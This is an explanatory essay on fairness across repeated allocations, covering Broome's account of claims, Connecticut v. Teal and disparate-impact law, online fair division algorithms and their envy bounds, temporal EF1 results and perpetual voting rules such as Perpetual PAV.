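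John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) distinguishes a person's claim to a good, which means we owe it to them, from reasons why giving it to them would merely be useful. In Broome's account, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If Ann and Ben have equal claims to a voucher that can't be split, the only way to satisfy both equally is to give it to neither, which wastes it. Tossing a coin is a partial substitute, because an equal chance gives each claim some recognition. But after the toss only one of them has the voucher, and Broome accepts that some unfairness remains.

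If a second voucher is coming, they can do better by taking turns. Separate draws would give each of them one voucher only on average. As with the dinners, taking turns guarantees each of them one, so it meets both claims, though one later than the other.

The drawback is that whoever goes second has to rely on a promise. Suppose there's a 50% chance that the voucher scheme closes after the first week. If Ann goes first, she is certain of a voucher and Ben has only a 50% chance of one. If they toss a coin for first place and then alternate, each can expect 0.75 vouchers, and if the scheme survives they get exactly one each. Separate weekly tosses also give each an expected 0.75, but if the scheme survives, one of them could get both vouchers and the other none. Tossing once for the order and then alternating is therefore the better method here.

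Individuals can take turns only if they come back. A clinic that sees each patient once can give every patient a fair chance, but it can arrange turns only between groups of patients.

### What repayment depends on

A later gain makes up for an earlier loss only if the loss can be reversed, the benefits lost and gained can be measured on the same scale, the gain goes to the people who suffered the loss, and their relationship with the system lasts long enough for them to receive it.

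Another dinner easily makes up for a missed one, but a missed tumour is not easy to reverse. In the *HealMed* tests, language models answered medical questions less accurately in Zulu than in English. Excellent answers next year would not help a patient who took the wrong dose this year. Many losses can be only partly reversed. A person who fails to get a job interview in March can have one in June, but may by then owe three months' rent.

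Benefits are commensurable if we can sensibly measure them on a single scale. Galanis and Veneziani assume that welfare can be compared between people and added up along a life. They consider this quite natural for income, but a simplification for subjective utility. The assumption is doubtful for an assistant. If one group gets worse answers about tax and better help with poems, its average quality score could equal another group's, but its members would still pay too much tax. Timing can also change the value of a single kind of benefit. A food parcel is worth more in a week with no other food than in a week with plenty.

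Repaying the same people is straightforward when the parties are Ann and Ben, but much harder for groups, whose members can change. Suppose a group has 100 users. In the first year each gets 10 units less than users in the other group, and in the second year each gets 10 units more. Between the years, 40 members leave and 40 join. Over the two years, the group totals are equal. But the 40 who left are down by 10 and never repaid, and the 40 who joined are up by 10 for a loss they didn't bear. Only the 60 who stayed are even. Newcomers to the other group may also receive less to offset an advantage they never had. If every member were replaced, the group totals could be equal even though no one had been repaid.

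The philosophical case for complete-lives equality relies on the loss and the gain belonging to one life, so offsetting a group's losses with its later gains needs a further argument. Sometimes the earlier loss carries over to later members. If a school system served parents badly and their children grew up poorer as a result, the children inherited part of the loss, and helping them makes up for some of it. A group may also own something in common, such as a newspaper or a clinic, that a later gain can restore. But anyone making this argument has to show such a connection in each case, and there may well be none between earlier and later users who merely share a dialect or an age bracket.

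The later a gain comes, the longer users must stay to receive it. If a tenth of a system's users leave every month, a gain that comes a year after the loss reaches only $0.9^{12}$, or about 28%, of the people it is meant for. The system may not last that long either, and its operator can change its policy. Making up for a loss within a week is therefore safer than doing so over the life of the product, which is a reason to balance gains and losses over short periods even when only the total matters morally.

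### The balanced total in Connecticut v. Teal

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a good result for a group can answer a complaint by some of its members. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a state welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To become permanent, they first had to pass a written test. They failed, were excluded from the rest of the process, and sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination.

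They relied on disparate impact, a doctrine from the Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* An employer can be liable under it for a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group disproportionately, unless the practice is related to the job. Plaintiffs don't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate.

More than a year after the employees sued, and about a month before the trial, the state made its promotions from the list of people who had passed. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, a description that the state disputed. The numbers for the two largest groups were as follows:

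| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate as a share of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 68% |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 170% |

Under federal guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, and the Black pass rate on the test was below that threshold. If Black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 38 would have done so instead of 26. But in the end, Black candidates were considerably more likely to be promoted than white candidates. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

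The Court rejected the defence by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the relevant part of Title VII protects "any individual" from practices that limit employment opportunities. The people who failed had lost the opportunity to compete on job-related criteria, and promoting other Black candidates did not give it back. Brennan cited an earlier case about a company that refused to hire women with preschool children. The rule was not excused even though women made up 75 to 80% of the people the company employed in that position. A balanced result could still help an employer accused of intentional discrimination, but intent wasn't at issue here. The state could still win by showing that the test measured skills that supervisors needed.

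Justice Lewis Powell replied for the dissenters that, since the employees had proved their case with group figures from one step of the process, the state should be able to answer with group figures from the whole process. In his view, if the process as a whole had no adverse effect on the group, there was no disparate impact. Powell also warned that the decision might push employers to drop tests or pay for expensive validation, and that public employers with little money might turn to simple quotas.

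Powell has a point about the evidence, because disparate impact is a comparison between groups and it seems odd to stop comparing at the step that favours the plaintiff. One could also argue that, before the test, a randomly chosen Black candidate had a 22.9% chance of promotion, which was better than a white candidate's. But group figures can be evidence of a barrier that harms particular people, and other people's success doesn't remove that harm. Candidates within a group also didn't all have the same chance. If the test measured something irrelevant to the job, people who were weak at it had a poor chance from the start, whatever their group's average.

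*Teal* clearly fails the same-people condition, because only those who passed the test could benefit from the later promotions. If the state had instead given a fair second chance to Teal and her colleagues, whom the test had shut out, the argument for counting the later gain would have been much stronger. The steps in *Teal* also belonged to one selection for one kind of job, so the ruling gives little guidance on small benefits that go back and forth between the same people for years.

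Regulators took a middle position. Under the guidelines of the time, federal agencies usually would not take enforcement action over one step of a process if the process as a whole had no adverse impact. The agencies added that this policy only set their own priorities, and that a person excluded by a single step could still go to court. They used the overall result to choose which cases to pursue, but it did not determine whether anyone had been wronged.

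### Disparate impact in 2026

*Teal* is still a precedent, but the federal government now opposes the disparate impact doctrine behind it. Congress wrote that doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff must show that a "particular employment practice" causes the disparity, so the focus stays on individual steps. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

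An executive order in 2025 led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they create liability for unequal effects alone and so press employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, disparate impact should be used only to expose likely intentional discrimination. The office would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and would require plaintiffs to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative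 exists.

On this reading, Teal and her colleagues could still challenge the test separately from the final result, but they would probably lose, because the state would need only a plausible link between the test and the job. The state's later correction might be harder to defend than the test, because the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a race-neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that used an AI system to even out past totals between racial groups would face the same objection.

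The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion mischaracterises how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose, according to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The EEOC has meanwhile sent the White House a proposal, for review, to withdraw its guidelines, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

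The outcome matters for automated hiring. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that traditional civil rights law is one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable when automated systems screen out qualified people. Burrows would ask whether an AI screener measures what the job requires, as the Court asked of Connecticut's test.

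A version of the bottom-line argument is now before the Supreme Court again. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a lawsuit by parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, who say that the admissions policy for four selective schools aims to disadvantage Asian American children. A lower court dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. In October 2026 the justices agreed to decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy intentionally discriminates against it. Because the claim concerns intent, a ruling for the parents would not necessarily change Title VII, but it would mean that a proportionate total does not automatically defeat a claim of intentional discrimination either.

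## How fair can the total be when benefits arrive one at a time?

A system can make up for an earlier loss only if something suitable arrives later, and it's often unclear what will arrive. A food bank, for example, has to send each crate of perishable food to a pantry on the day it comes, before the staff know what the next crate will hold. Computer scientists call this problem online fair division, where "online" means that each decision is made without knowing what will arrive later.

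In the basic model, $T$ indivisible items arrive one at a time. When item $t$ arrives, the system receives each party $i$'s value for it, $v_{it}$, between 0 and 1, and must immediately and permanently give the item to one of the $n$ parties. Values are additive. Unfairness is measured as the largest envy between any two parties after all the items have been allocated.

If all the items were available at the start, the parties could take turns picking their favourite remaining item, and nobody would envy anybody else by more than the value of one item. This method doesn't work when items arrive one at a time, because the parties can't pick items that haven't arrived.

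### Sensible rules that fail

A simple substitute, handing out the items in turn as they arrive, can produce very unequal totals. *Perpetual Fully Online Horizon-Free Approximate Fairness* (Kahana, Segal-Halevi and Hazon, 2026) describes a sequence in which every odd item is worth 1 to both parties and every even item is worth almost nothing. If Ann takes the odd items and Ben the even ones, then after 10,000 items Ann has a total value of 5,000 and Ben has almost none.

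A system could instead always help whoever has least. Suppose Ann and Ben both value the first item at 1, and Ann gets it. Ann values every later item at 1, but Ben values each at only 0.01, so he needs 100 of them to catch up by his own valuation. By then Ann has one item, and Ben has 100 that she values as highly as her own.

Giving each item to the most envious party fails too. *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time* (Benade, Kazachkov and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the first two items leave Ann and Ben each slightly envious of the other. After that, each new item is one that the more envious party barely wants and the other wants a lot. The more envious party receives it, so their own envy hardly changes and the other's rises by 1. Each party's envy grows by 1 every two items, so after 10,000 items it is about 5,000, and both would be happier if they swapped everything.

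These sequences are contrived because theorists test what a rule can guarantee by imagining an adversary who knows the rule and chooses the values to make envy as large as possible. An adaptive adversary sees who received each item before choosing the values of the next, while a non-adaptive one must fix the whole sequence before the system allocates anything. Food banks rarely face a real adversary, but the adaptive case also covers ordinary ways in which the past affects the future, such as a pantry that has plenty of bread and now wants something else. The distinction matters only for rules that involve chance, because an adversary can work out in advance everything that a deterministic rule will do.

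### What a random draw guarantees

The simplest rule that survives an adaptive adversary ignores the values altogether and gives each item to a party chosen uniformly at random.

Consider how $i$'s envy of $j$ changes. With probability $1/n$ the item goes to $j$, and the difference $v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i)$ rises by $v_{it}$. With probability $1/n$ it goes to $i$, and the difference falls by the same amount. Otherwise nothing changes between these two. The expected change is zero, and its variance is $2v_{it}^2/n$, which is at most $2/n$. Benade and colleagues prove that the adversary can do no better than to make every item worth 1 to everyone. The steps are then independent, so their variances add up to $2T/n$, and the typical gap is the square root of that:

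$$\sqrt{\frac{2T}{n}}.$$

With two parties and 10,000 items, this comes to 100. One party might end up with 5,050 items and the other with 4,950, a gap of 0.01 per item. The gap keeps growing with the number of items, but more slowly than the number itself:

| Items given out | Typical gap between two parties | Gap per item |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

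Envy of this kind is called vanishing because envy divided by the number of items tends to zero. The name is somewhat misleading, since a person can still be far behind in total, for example by 1,000 meals.

The square root describes one pair of parties. With many parties there are $n(n-1)$ possible envies, and the largest of them will be above the typical size, which is where the logarithms in these results come from. Benade and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent steps can stray, to show that the expected maximum is at most of order $\sqrt{T \log T / n}$. Neoh and Teh (2026), in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division*, give a version with explicit constants. Let $L$ be the natural logarithm of $n(n-1)/\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest envy is no more than

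$$2\sqrt{\frac{TL}{n}} + \frac{L}{3}.$$

For two parties, 10,000 items and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 273.

Random assignment has two drawbacks that the final gap doesn't show. First, the running total can favour the same party for a very long time. With two parties and items of equal value, the running gap is a coin-tossing random walk, and by the arcsine law there is about a 41% chance that the same party leads for at least 90% of the time. Second, random assignment can be wasteful. If half the items are worth 1 to Ann and 0.01 to Ben, and the other half the reverse, coin tosses give about half the items to the person who hardly wants them. *Fair and Efficient Online Allocations* proves that no algorithm can give nontrivial guarantees of both fairness and efficiency against a worst-case adversary, although both are possible when the values come from probability distributions.

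### Replacing chance with a penalty

It would be more satisfying to have a rule that looks at who wants the item and who is behind. Benade and colleagues build one out of the analysis of the random draw. Let $f_{ij}(t)$ be how much more $i$ values $j$'s items than its own after $t$ items, and let $\lambda$ be the largest envy they are willing to accept at the end. They define a penalty, called a potential function:

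$$\phi(t) = \sum_{i \neq j} C^{\,T-t}\, e^{\,s\,(f_{ij}(t) - \lambda)}.$$

The constants $s > 0$ and $C > 1$ depend only on $T$ and $n$. Because the penalty is exponential in each envy, one large envy adds more to it than several small ones. The factor $C^{\,T-t}$ allows for the drift that random assignment could still cause in the remaining items, and it shrinks to 1 as they run out. The system gives each arriving item to whichever party results in the smallest penalty.

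The proof uses three properties of $\phi(t)$. First, it is always an upper bound on the sum, over all pairs $(i, j)$, of the probability that $i$'s envy of $j$ would end above $\lambda$ if the system assigned all remaining items at random. Second, for a suitable $\lambda$, $\phi$ starts below 1. Third, $\phi$ never rises, because its average over the $n$ possible recipients of each item is no higher than its current value, so at least one choice of recipient doesn't increase it. After the last item, nothing random remains, so the sum of probabilities is the number of pairs whose envy exceeds $\lambda$. That number is at most $\phi(T)$, which is below 1, so no pair's envy exceeds $\lambda$.

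The resulting guarantee is $\lambda = 10\sqrt{T \log n / n}$, or about 589 for two parties and 10,000 items. A random draw would almost never produce a gap that large, and the constant 10 is mostly an artefact of the proof. Compared with a random draw, the penalty adds certainty and a reason for each decision. It also avoids the problem with the most-envious rule. Suppose Ann is slightly more envious than Ben, and an item arrives that is worth 0.01 to her and 1 to him. The penalty favours giving it to Ben, because that raises Ann's envy by only 0.01, while giving it to Ann would raise Ben's by 1.

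Waiting can also reduce envy. A food bank, for example, could hold the day's donations until the evening and then divide them together. If items arrive in batches of $m$, Benade and colleagues show how to keep the final envy to the order of $\sqrt{T \log n / m}$. Roughly, the system can divide each batch almost evenly, so each batch counts as one small step of the walk, which then has only $T/m$ steps. Ten thousand items in batches of 100 behave more like 100 single items. This bound is lower than the one for single items only if each batch has more items than there are parties.

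### Why no rule does much better

Against an adaptive adversary, the square-root bound on envy is close to the best possible. For two parties, the adversary from *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time* begins with an item worth 1 to both. If Ann gets it, the next item is worth 1 to her but only 0.87 to Ben. If Ben gets that one, he values his item 0.13 less than Ann's, and the adversary starts again. After a hundred repetitions, he is 13 behind.

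The system can avoid this by letting Ann pull further ahead. The next items are then worth slightly less to Ben each time, 0.82 and so on, so coming back from a longer lead adds less envy per round trip. But the lead itself also creates envy. If Ann is $K$ items ahead, Ben's envy is about $K^r$, where $r$ is a number just below 1 that sets how quickly the values decline. Going back and forth at that distance for the rest of the sequence adds envy on the order of $T K^{r-2}$. The system does best with $K$ near $\sqrt{T}$, where both amounts are about $T^{r/2}$. If Ben takes the lead instead, the adversary uses the same strategy with their roles swapped. Once the envy is large enough, the adversary can make every later item worthless, so the system can't reduce it.

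For $n$ parties, the bound is of order $(T/n)^{r/2}$ for every $r < 1$, which comes arbitrarily close to $\sqrt{T/n}$ without reaching it. Kahana and colleagues have since removed the exponent $r$ with a construction in which some party falls short of its proportional share by at least about $\sqrt{t}/(2en)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. Their bound shrinks faster as the number of parties increases, but it grows exactly as the square root of time.

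All of this depends heavily on the adversary's ability to react. *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy* (Halpern, Psomas and colleagues, 2025) shows that against a sequence fixed in advance, the best achievable envy is only about $\sqrt{\log T}$. For 10,000 items, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 and $\sqrt{\log T}$ is about 3, although the constants in front differ. If every party's value for every item is an independent draw from one distribution, envy can stay below a constant with high probability, however many items there are. Blind random assignment, which the survey *Online Fair Division* (2019) describes as nearly optimal, is therefore nearly optimal only against an adversary that can react. If 10,000 items are each worth 1 to both parties, assigning them by coin toss leaves a gap of about 100, while alternating leaves a gap of at most 1.

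The algorithm that Halpern and colleagues use for independent draws illustrates fairness that exists only at the end. It gives most items to whoever values them most and lets envy build up. It then reduces that envy by giving a final stretch of items, of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$, to parties whom the others don't envy much. Just before that stretch, envy measured on the totals might be of order $\sqrt{T}$.

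The potential function has a similar weakness, because it needs to know $T$ and guarantees nothing before item $T$. Kahana and colleagues give a two-party example in which envy under this method grows in proportion to the number of items up to about item $\sqrt{T}$. Restarting the algorithm with a longer horizon whenever the old one runs out doesn't directly fix the totals in between. Their own rule uses a different penalty that doesn't depend on an end date. After every item $t$, and without knowing the largest value in advance, it keeps $i$'s envy of $j$ to the order of $\sqrt{t \log n/n}$ times the value to $i$ of the best item that $j$ has received. So for goods of this kind, fairness at every step is little harder to achieve than fairness at the end, provided that we accept a slowly growing gap.

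### When a small gap is somebody's whole share

In September 2026 Neoh and Teh proved something that looks at first like a contradiction of all this. Let $G$ be the set of all the items. Party $i$'s proportional share is $v_i(G)/n$. An allocation is $\alpha$-PROP$k$ if every party would have at least a fraction $\alpha$ of that share after adding some $k$ of the items that went to others:

$$v_i(A_i \cup S_i) \ge \alpha \cdot \frac{v_i(G)}{n} \quad \text{for some } S_i \subseteq G \setminus A_i \text{ with } |S_i| \le k.$$

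Neoh and Teh show that no online algorithm can guarantee this against an adaptive adversary, for any fixed $\alpha$ above zero and any fixed $k$. For example, an algorithm cannot guarantee even a thousandth of a share with a hundred extra items added. The result holds even if the system knows the number of items, if all values lie between 0 and 1, or if the system makes random choices.

Yet the system can also keep envy down to about $\sqrt{T}$. The two results are compatible because the envy limit applies to an absolute gap, while the other result concerns a fraction of each party's own total. If Ben values all 10,000 items at 1, his share is 5,000, and a gap of 100 leaves him with at least 4,950, or 99% of it. If he values only 100 of the items, his share is 50. Should Ann get all 100, Ben has nothing he values, but his envy of 100 is still within the limit, because the limit grows with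 the number of items that arrive, whether or not he wants them.

In the proof, the adversary keeps the parties' totals from ever being large compared with single items. Allowing $k$ extra items instead of one can improve the fraction by at most a factor of $k$, so it is enough to defeat every fraction with one extra item, and two parties suffice. The adversary tracks each party's slack, which is how far the party is above the required level, divided by the value of the best item it has missed. Suppose the target is half a proportional share, so each of the two parties must reach a quarter of their own total value for all the items. If Ann and Ben are each 2 above that level, and the best item each has missed is worth 10, each has a slack of 0.2. When another item worth 10 to both arrives, whoever misses it needs 2.5 more than before but has gained nothing, and so falls 0.5 below the required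 level.

It is harder to get both of them that low, but the adversary can reduce the slack whatever the system does. It first offers an item that is far more valuable to Ben than anything so far and almost worthless to Ann. If Ann gets it, it becomes the best item Ben has missed, and his earlier surplus is small by comparison. If Ben gets it, Ann loses a little slack, and the adversary offers a similar item. The adversary then offers items that matter to Ben and matter slightly, but increasingly, to Ann. If the system gives them all to Ann, Ben's slack runs out. Once it gives one to Ben, Ann has lost more by missing that item than she gained from the earlier ones.

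This requires values on very different scales and an opponent who sees the earlier assignments. If the sequence is fixed beforehand, random assignment does guarantee, with probability $1-\delta$, a fraction of a share plus one item, where the fraction is of order $1/\log(n/\delta)$. Neoh and Teh compare random assignment with a rule called Like, which draws lots only among the parties who want the item. Suppose there are 100 parties and only two of them want any of the 10,000 items. If all 100 are in the draw, each of the two gets about 100 items, and the typical gap between them is 14. Under Like, each gets about 5,000, and the typical gap is 100. The first outcome is fairer when measured by envy between the two, but both would prefer the second.

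### One number per party

The impossibility no longer holds if the system knows in advance how much each party $i$ will value its favourite item, written $p_i$. The system doesn't need to know when that item will come or what else will arrive. A food bank, for instance, might know only that no donation will be larger than a lorryload.

An earlier method used this information to guarantee each of $n$ parties at least $1/n$ of a proportional share, counting the best item that the party missed. For 100 parties, that is 1%. Neoh and Teh raise the figure to 19/30, or about 63%, for any number of parties and against an adaptive adversary. If ten parties divide items worth 300 in total to Ann, her proportional share is 30 and her guarantee is at least 19. If the best item she missed was worth 4 to her, the items she received are worth at least 15.

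Knowing $p_i$ helps because the adversary can no longer keep changing the scale. The system can measure each party's slack in units of $p_i$ from the beginning and count the one extra item before it arrives. It then gives each item to the party that keeps the total penalty lowest. Each party's penalty is a decreasing function $f$ of its slack, and $f(x)$ behaves like $1/x$ near zero. The fraction 19/30 comes from bounding the total penalty. Every party starts with a penalty of $f(1)$, which is slightly less than 30/19, so the total starts below $30n/19$. Some choice of recipient always keeps the total from rising above its starting level. A party whose slack fell to zero would alone have a penalty above $30n/19$, so no party's slack ever reaches zero.

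The guarantee weakens gradually if the predictions are wrong. With ten parties and predictions up to 25% too high, it falls from 63% to about 51% of a share. If the system also knows how many items are coming, one allocation can both meet the 19/30 standard and keep envy to about the square-root level, in units of $p_i$. But even with exact knowledge of every $p_i$, the system cannot guarantee any positive fraction of the envy-based standard that most of the literature on indivisible items uses.

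### Fairness after every item when the future is known

That standard is envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), under which dropping one item from the other party's collection must end any envy:

$$v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\}) \quad \text{for some } g \in A_j.$$

When the items are tasks that nobody wants, EF1 requires that a party's envy disappear once one task is removed from their own share. An EF1 allocation always exists when all the items are available together. In *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, Elkind, Lam and colleagues (2024) ask whether a planner who knows every future item and value can keep the allocation EF1 after each arrival. University departments that order equipment with known delivery dates are in roughly this position.

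An example in *Closing Gaps in Temporal Fair Division for Chores* (Teh, 2026) shows why it helps to know which tasks are coming. Three tasks arrive one at a time. They take Ann 3, 1 and 3 units of effort, and Ben 1, 3 and 3. Suppose Ann does the first and Ben the second. Each has one task, so EF1 holds, but neither can take the third without breaking it. If Ann does, she has 3 units of effort left even after ignoring one of her tasks, while Ben's single task would have taken her only 1. The same problem arises if Ben takes it. If Ben instead does the first task and Ann the second, either of them can take the third and EF1 still holds.

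With two parties, a planner can always find such a schedule. Elkind and colleagues' method for tasks goes through the list and gives each task to someone who doesn't currently envy the other. If a task would leave both of them envious, the method swaps everything they have received since the last point when neither was envious. The swap changes only the plan, so no one has to redo any work. For Ann and Ben, the method starts with the bad assignment. After the second task, each would prefer the other's, so it swaps them. An earlier algorithm does the same for goods.

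The guarantee fails with three parties. Elkind and colleagues reproduce a 2019 example with 23 goods for which every plan violates EF1 at some point. They conjectured that the same was true of tasks, and Teh proved it in November 2026 in a much stronger form. For any factor, such as a million, there is a list of nine tasks for three people such that, under every plan, someone at some point judges their own work to be more than a million times as much as another person's, even after ignoring their own worst task. So no finite relaxation of this type always works, even with perfect knowledge of the future.

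Fairness throughout is not hopeless for three people. The factor compares two amounts, and it becomes very large when the other person's pile costs almost nothing, even if the absolute difference is modest. For some lists of 19 tasks, no plan satisfies EF1 throughout, even though the costs are all arbitrarily close to equal. With costs so similar, any sensible rota misses the standard by a tiny amount. Exact EF1 at every step is fragile, and whether a failure matters depends on its size.

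Requiring EF1 at every step can also conflict with Pareto optimality, even with two parties, as Elkind and colleagues show. Teh gives a two-party example in which exact fairness at every step can multiply the total effort by any factor, while relaxing the standard by a tiny percentage removes all the extra effort. For a fixed number of parties, an algorithm can find a plan that is almost as fair as possible and takes no more total effort than whichever of the fairest plans takes the least. For a real rota, this is probably more useful than knowing whether a perfect plan exists. That question is NP-hard for both goods and tasks, so no fast method can answer it in general unless P = NP.

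### Adding up envy over time

Goldberg and colleagues drop the pass-or-fail test and measure how much envy there was and how long it lasted. If $c_t$ is the largest envy between any two parties after item $t$, their objective is to minimise

$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_T,$$

which is the area under the curve of worst envy. The planner again knows all the items and values in advance.

In one example, Ann and Ben agree on the value of every item. With 11 items, the first ten are worth 9.9 each and the last is worth 100. One plan gives Ann the ten small items and Ben the large one. The other alternates the small items between them and then gives Ben the large one.

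| After item | Gap if Ann gets all ten small items | Gap if they alternate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 29.7 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 39.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 49.5 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 69.3 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 79.2 | 0 |
| 9 | 89.1 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Sum | 545.5 | 149.5 |

Someone who looks only at the end will choose the plan with a final gap of 1, the smallest possible. That plan accumulates 545.5 units of envy along the way, while the plan with a final gap of 100 accumulates 149.5. If the same value of 99 were spread over 100 small items, the totals would be 5,000.5 and 149.5, so the difference can grow without limit.

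I wouldn't want to be Ben under the first plan if the items took ten years to arrive.

But the sum depends on when we stop counting. If no more items come and the two of them keep what they have, each further period adds 1 to the first plan's sum and 100 to the other's. After four periods both sums are 549.5, and from then on the plan that looked worse is ahead. The measure therefore suits a process that has a natural end or in which later items will close the gap. For a permanent allocation, such as housing, it is suitable only if we keep counting after the last flat has been allocated.

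The sum also doesn't show who bore the envy, because $c_t$ is the worst case at each moment, regardless of which party it affects. Goldberg and colleagues note that their objective need not spread envy evenly, though the sum is never more than $n$ times the largest amount that any one party accumulates. Quite different plans can also have the same sum. If Ann gets the tenth item as well as the ninth, the gap after item 10 is 19.8 and the final gap is 80.2, but the sum is still 149.5.

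Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can find a plan whose sum is guaranteed to be within a constant multiple of the minimum, even when all parties have identical values or when every value is 0 or 1. With a fixed number of parties who have identical whole-number values, a fast algorithm can get as close to the minimum as desired. If the planner can also choose the order, as a food bank with pallets in storage can, a simple greedy method comes within 50% of the minimum for two parties with identical values.

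### What an assistant lacks

Most of the assumptions behind these results don't hold for an assistant that answers questions. One reason is that the assistant doesn't choose the recipient. A food bank can send a crate to any pantry, but the answer to Ben's question goes to Ben, so the system can't use a potential function to improve fairness by sending it to Ann. The developer can instead vary how good the answers are.

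The values are also unknown. Every rule described above except the blind draw and simple turn-taking requires knowing how much the parties value the items, and measuring envy also requires knowing how much Ben would have valued what Ann received. An assistant rarely learns what its answer was worth even to the person who asked. A bound on the gap is also less useful when a few items are worth far more than the rest. A gap of 100 is small across 10,000 items worth at most 1 each. But if one answer about a drug dose matters as much as thousands of answers about recipes, a bound of 100 times the largest value allows almost any gap.

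Users also join and leave. Someone who joins today has received nothing, while a long-standing user has had thousands of answers. If envy is measured by comparing these totals, the newcomer's envy is very large, even though nobody has treated them badly.

The theory fits better where an assistant's operator rations something. Kahana and colleagues mention a controller that assigns processor time and memory to computing jobs as they arrive, thousands of times a second. When servers are busy, an operator has to decide whose request runs next, and it can observe the waiting times. Nobody knows how many requests are still to come, so a rule that needs no end date is a natural candidate. The operator would still have to decide whether the parties are individual accounts with equal claims or groups with claims proportional to their size.

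## What if every group must live with the same decision?

An operator with busy servers can run Ann's request first today and Ben's first tomorrow. It can't treat people separately like this when one decision covers everybody, as when a company's shared assistant has a single default tone or a platform applies one moderation rule to every post. The ten diners also share one decision. Envy is a poor measure of fairness in these cases, so fairness is better judged by how often each person gets a decision they like.

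In perpetual voting, which Lackner introduced in 2020, the same people vote in every round. Each voter approves one or more of the available options, and a rule then picks one option for everybody. A voter wins the round if they approved the chosen option and loses it otherwise. The options and people's tastes can change completely from one round to the next, and the rule can use only information from past and current rounds.

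### Giving more weight to people who have lost

Most of these rules give each voter a weight, add up the weights of each option's supporters and pick the option with the highest sum. Ordinary approval voting keeps every weight at 1, so the largest group wins every time. One simple alternative gives a voter who has won $s$ rounds a weight of $1/(1+s)$. Lackner and Jan Maly call this rule Perpetual PAV, after the older method it adapts, proportional approval voting.

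For the dinners, all six lovers of French food start with a weight of 1, drop to 1/2 after one French dinner, to 1/3 after two, and so on. If ties go to the larger group, the first ten weeks look like this:

| Week | French total | Indian total | Thai total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | French |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | French |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Indian |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | French |
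| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | French |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 | Indian |
| 7 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | French |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | French |
| 9 | 0.86 | 1 | 1 | Indian |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1 | Thai |

The result is 6, 3 and 1, as with the rota, although nobody told the rule how large the groups were or how many dinners to expect. (Dividing by 1, 2, 3 and so on is also how the D'Hondt method allocates parliamentary seats to parties.)

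Lackner calls this property simple proportionality. If $n$ voters each approve one option, and neither the options nor the votes ever change, then over $n$ rounds every voter should win exactly as many rounds as there are voters who approve the same option. The requirement is weak, because real tastes change and overlap, but it still rules out approval voting and every rule whose weights depend only on how many rounds a voter has lost.

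### Long losing streaks

The Thai diner waits ten weeks for a first win, but the wait would be much longer if the ten people had first agreed on 99 dinners in a row. Everybody's weight would then be 1/100. When their tastes diverge, the French total starts at 6/100 and the Indian total at 3/100, and it takes 100 French dinners to bring the French total down to 3/100. The majority keeps control for years because of those early weeks in which nobody lost anything, and the Thai diner waits through about 700 dinners.

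A dry spell is a run of losses. Lackner and Maly prove that no rule can limit the length of dry spells if its weights depend only on the number of wins or only on the number of losses. The rule must take into account when the wins happened. Perpetual Reset does this by adding 1 to a voter's weight after each loss and returning it to 1 after a win. With $n$ voters, nobody can lose $2n-2$ rounds in a row, so the longest possible dry spell for ten diners is 17 dinners.

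However, Perpetual Reset is not proportional. In the dinner example, it happens to produce six French dinners, three Indian and one Thai over the first ten weeks. From week 11, it repeats a seven-week cycle of four French dinners, two Indian and one Thai, so the Thai diner decides a seventh of the dinners instead of a tenth.

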